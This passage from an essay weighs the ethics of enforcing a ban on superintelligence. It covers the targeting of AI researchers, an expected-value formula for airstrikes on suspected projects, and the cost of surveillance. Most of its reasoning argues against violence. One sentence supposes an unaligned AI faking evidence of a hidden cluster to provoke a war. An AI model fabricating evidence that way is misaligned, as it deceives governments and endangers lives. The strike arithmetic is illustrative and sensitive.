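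Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann take the opposite view in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025). They argue that weapons research is only indirect participation in hostilities, that deliberately killing civilian scientists is a war crime, and that the American position, which treats key weapons scientists as potential targets, is a minority one. All three accept that an enemy may attack scientists who belong to the armed forces. Dumont and Budelmann seem closer to the ordinary rule. Schmitt's position depends on an exception for nuclear weapons, and a government could claim the same exception for any technology it feared enough.

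An AI researcher would fit that exception badly. A superintelligence could do enough harm, but its designers would be many steps removed from that harm, and most of them would not be trying to help one army defeat another. A civilian developing cyberweapons for an army at war would fit better. But these rules apply only during an armed conflict. Writing about the earlier killings in Iran, the philosopher Don Howard argues that a weapons scientist could be a legitimate target only if the country was in such a conflict. Even then, killing a lawful target does not make the war itself lawful, as Verfassungsblog (2026) explains in discussing the killing of Iran's supreme leader.

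In peacetime the standard is much stricter. Public Discourse (2026), an American journal that often draws on natural law theory, gives only two possible justifications for killing a foreign leader: punishment by a proper authority and defence against an attack. Neither would normally cover an AI researcher. Punishment requires a trial, and killing in defence requires that nothing less would stop the threat. A researcher asleep at home does not meet the second condition, because the danger comes from the machines, and a state that can reach the researcher can probably damage the machines' power supply.

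Some philosophers argue that weapons scientists can lose part of their moral protection if they knowingly contribute to an unjust threat. This is plausible for someone who designs a bomb for a government that has promised to use it. It is much less plausible for an engineer who believes the model is safe, or whose government has threatened her family. Coercion matters a great deal morally, even though Schmitt thinks it makes no legal difference.

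Killing scientists may also fail to stop their work. The Week's *A death in Tehran*, a collection of opinions on the 2012 killing of Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, includes the claim that he was helping to prepare a genocide. It also quotes Ali Vaez and Charles Ferguson, who thought that he was "replaceable" and that his death would rally Iranians behind their government. Providence (2020), an American Christian magazine on foreign policy, discusses the killing of another scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, as a use of force short of war, but warns that war may look like the only option if such measures fail. Tobey's *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets* (2012) describes such plots as "products of desperation".

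One of those plots shows how easily the killer could be wrong. In December 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball catcher, to a lecture in Zurich by the German physicist Werner Heisenberg. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to shoot Heisenberg if the lecture suggested that Germany was close to an atomic bomb. The decision depended on how well Berg could follow a talk on theoretical physics. He decided that the lecture did not suggest this, and he did not shoot. Germany was in fact nowhere near a bomb.

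A further reason to protect researchers is that a ban on superintelligence would rely on them to report secret projects. Few people would contact a foreign embassy if that country had been killing their colleagues. Physics World (2025) warns that if governments tolerate the killing of scientists in Iran, researchers in China, Europe, Russia or the United States could be next. It seems right to rule out killing AI researchers, except those serving in an army at war, who run the same risks as other soldiers.

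### Weighing the risks of a strike

The tests of proportionality and chance of success require an estimate of what a strike would prevent and what it might cause. A government could make the estimate with these quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the suspected project exists.
- *c* is the chance that the project, if nobody stops it, would kill everyone.
- *s* is the chance that the strike would stop it for good.
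- *H* is the number of people a superintelligence would kill.
- *e* is the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war.
- *W* is the number of people that war would kill.
- *D* is the number of people the strike itself would kill.

On this measure, the strike is better than doing nothing if

*p* × *c* × *s* × *H* > *e* × *W* + *D*

Suppose that *p* is 80 per cent, *c* is 10 per cent, *s* is 50 per cent and *H* is 8 billion, roughly the world's population. These numbers are illustrative, like all those below. The strike would then save 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 8 billion, or 320 million lives on average. If *e* is 2 per cent and *W* is 5 billion, close to a 2022 estimate of deaths from famine after a war between the United States and Russia, the strike would also cause 100 million deaths on average. The deaths in the building would hardly affect the total, so the strike would save a net 220 million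 lives or so.

If *c* is 1 per cent instead of 10, the strike saves 32 million lives on average and still kills 100 million people, so the government should not attack. The strike saves more lives than it takes only if *c* is above about 3.1 per cent. Changes to the other estimates can also reverse the conclusion.

| Assumptions | Average lives saved | Average lives lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
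| Starting numbers, *c* = 10% | 320 million | 100 million | Strike |
| *c* = 1% | 32 million | 100 million | Do not strike |
| *c* = 10%, *e* = 10% | 320 million | 500 million | Do not strike |
| *c* = 10%, *p* = 20% | 80 million | 100 million | Do not strike |
| *c* = 1%, *H* = 80 billion | 320 million | 100 million | Strike |

The last row counts 72 billion future people who would never be born if humanity died out, and assumes that a nuclear war would not prevent their births. Someone who counts future people may therefore favour a strike even at a 1 per cent risk. Two readers of the TIME essay had a similar argument in 2023. One thought Yudkowsky's proposals were "deranged" if the risk was about 1 per cent but sensible if it was above 50. The other replied that 1 per cent of 8 billion people is 80 million, which would justify decades of safety research. Both could be right, because bombing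 may need a much higher risk to justify it than research does.

The same calculation can define "last resort" precisely. With the starting numbers, the strike saves a net 220 million lives on average. If there were time to try only one measure, a peaceful one that risked no war would save more lives on average if it had more than about a 34 per cent chance of stopping the project. To justify the strike as a last resort, a government would therefore need to show that sanctions, sabotage or an offer had less than about a one in three chance of success, even though bombing might have a one in two chance.

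*c* should be the danger from the particular project. Many people who put the overall risk from superintelligence at 10 per cent would give a much lower figure for one run slightly above MIRI's limit. And if somebody else would build the same system a year later, the strike would gain a year and little else. Yudkowsky himself makes this objection to attacking one company while the others carry on.

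### Objections to deciding by arithmetic

Nobody knows the numbers in this calculation well enough to rely on the result. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, breaks the question of whether China would sabotage an American project into steps. It puts the first step, which concerns how well China will understand the stakes, at about 70 per cent. Four steps at 70 per cent each would leave a chance of only 24 per cent, and nobody has any data on most of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that many policymakers will dismiss the danger as science fiction because they lack evidence and experience. Other leaders may overestimate it for the same reason. When changing one guess by a factor of three would change the decision between war and peace, an honest analyst would often have to say that the calculation gives no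 answer.

A government that wants to attack could also choose probabilities that justify it. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, the American vice-president Dick Cheney said in 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. This ignores the harm done by responding in the 99 cases out of 100 where the suspicion is wrong. The same mistake is easy to make with superintelligence, because almost any probability of everyone dying means a large number of expected deaths.

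False alarms are common enough to matter. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan, which the US government linked to nerve gas production. The main physical evidence was a soil sample, and the government never proved the claim. The factory had made a large share of Sudan's medicines. An unaligned system that would benefit from a war might even fake evidence of a hidden cluster in a nuclear-armed country.

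A calculation for a single strike also understates the dangers of a policy of repeated strikes. If each strike carries a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war, ten strikes carry a risk of about 18 per cent. States would also respond by hiding or burying their data centres, which would make later suspicions less reliable and later strikes less effective. Critics have asked what the United States would do if China gave it six months to dismantle OpenAI or have its data centres bombed. It would almost certainly refuse, partly because giving in would invite further demands.

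Many philosophers would add that people have rights that cannot be overridden by adding up harms and benefits. With the numbers above, it makes no difference whether the strike kills five people or five thousand. But the cleaners and technicians inside did not choose to endanger the world, and the attacker should go to some trouble to save them even if their deaths would not change the result of the calculation.

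Leaders who refuse to do the calculation will still weigh these risks, but less openly. The calculation is most useful for ruling out attacks. If a strike fails the test even on the attacker's own estimates, the attacker should not launch it. If it passes only with the most alarming estimate of *c*, the government should treat it as failing. Even a strike that passes on sceptics' estimates would still have to meet the other requirements of a just war.

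### The cost of the search

Most people who suffered under a ban would be researchers under surveillance, owners of confiscated chips, and people whom investigators wrongly suspected. Their losses count, along with those from airstrikes, when judging whether enforcement is proportionate.

Suspicion of scientists has often fallen on the wrong people. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative to combat economic espionage, but increasingly used it to pursue academics for failing to disclose ties to China. The department charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. It ended the programme in 2022, after critics complained that it encouraged bias against people of Chinese descent. Many leading AI researchers in the United States were born in China, so officials monitoring researchers under a ban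 could easily make the same mistake.

Such treatment can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of being a communist and took away his security clearance. They kept him under partial house arrest for five years before letting him go to China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles. A ban that treated its best researchers as suspects might drive some of them to work for the one government willing to hire them.

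Broad surveillance may find very little. For years after the September 2001 attacks, the US government secretly collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. In 2014 an official oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after the public learned about it. A government enforcing an AI ban would probably find more by monitoring chip sales and large electricity users, and it would intrude on far fewer people's privacy.

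Emergency powers tend to last. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later, because each president had renewed it. A ban on superintelligence might also last for decades, so it would be a mistake to base it on powers intended for a crisis. Legislators could instead make the ordinary controls permanent and require a vote every year or two to keep the more intrusive ones, such as tracking where researchers live.

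Some critics think safeguards like these would not be enough. They argue that research would move to countries with weaker rules and that better algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous systems on home computers. Enforcing a long ban would then require a world government, or something close to a global police state, to watch everyone. A permanent tyranny might itself be one of the worst things that could happen to humanity.

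Supporters of a ban reply that people made similar predictions about nuclear weapons. In 1961 the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for a world authority with irresistible military power to prevent nuclear war. No such authority exists, and only about nine countries have the bomb. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* points out that nobody has to obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in daily life. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a ban could be similarly unobtrusive, because it would mainly restrict specialised chips such as the H100. Most people will never own an H100, so a rule about where owners may keep theirs would hardly affect most people.

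This reply is convincing for today's technology but weakens with time. If Anyone Builds It concedes that in ten years meaningful AI development may be possible on an ordinary laptop, unless governments restrict research into chips and algorithms. The police-state objection therefore applies mainly to a ban that starts late or lets efficiency research continue. An early ban would spare the public but burden a few thousand researchers much more heavily, because they would lose some of their freedom to work and publish. They would have a strong claim to compensation, a fair hearing and a way off the list.

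Surveillance would also be needed without a ban, because governments racing to build superintelligence would have to guard their laboratories, vet their scientists and spy on one another. The winner might also end up with more power than any government has ever had. A police force that enforces a ban can become oppressive, but citizens have sometimes voted out or overthrown oppressive governments. They would have much less chance against a government with a superintelligence that obeyed it.
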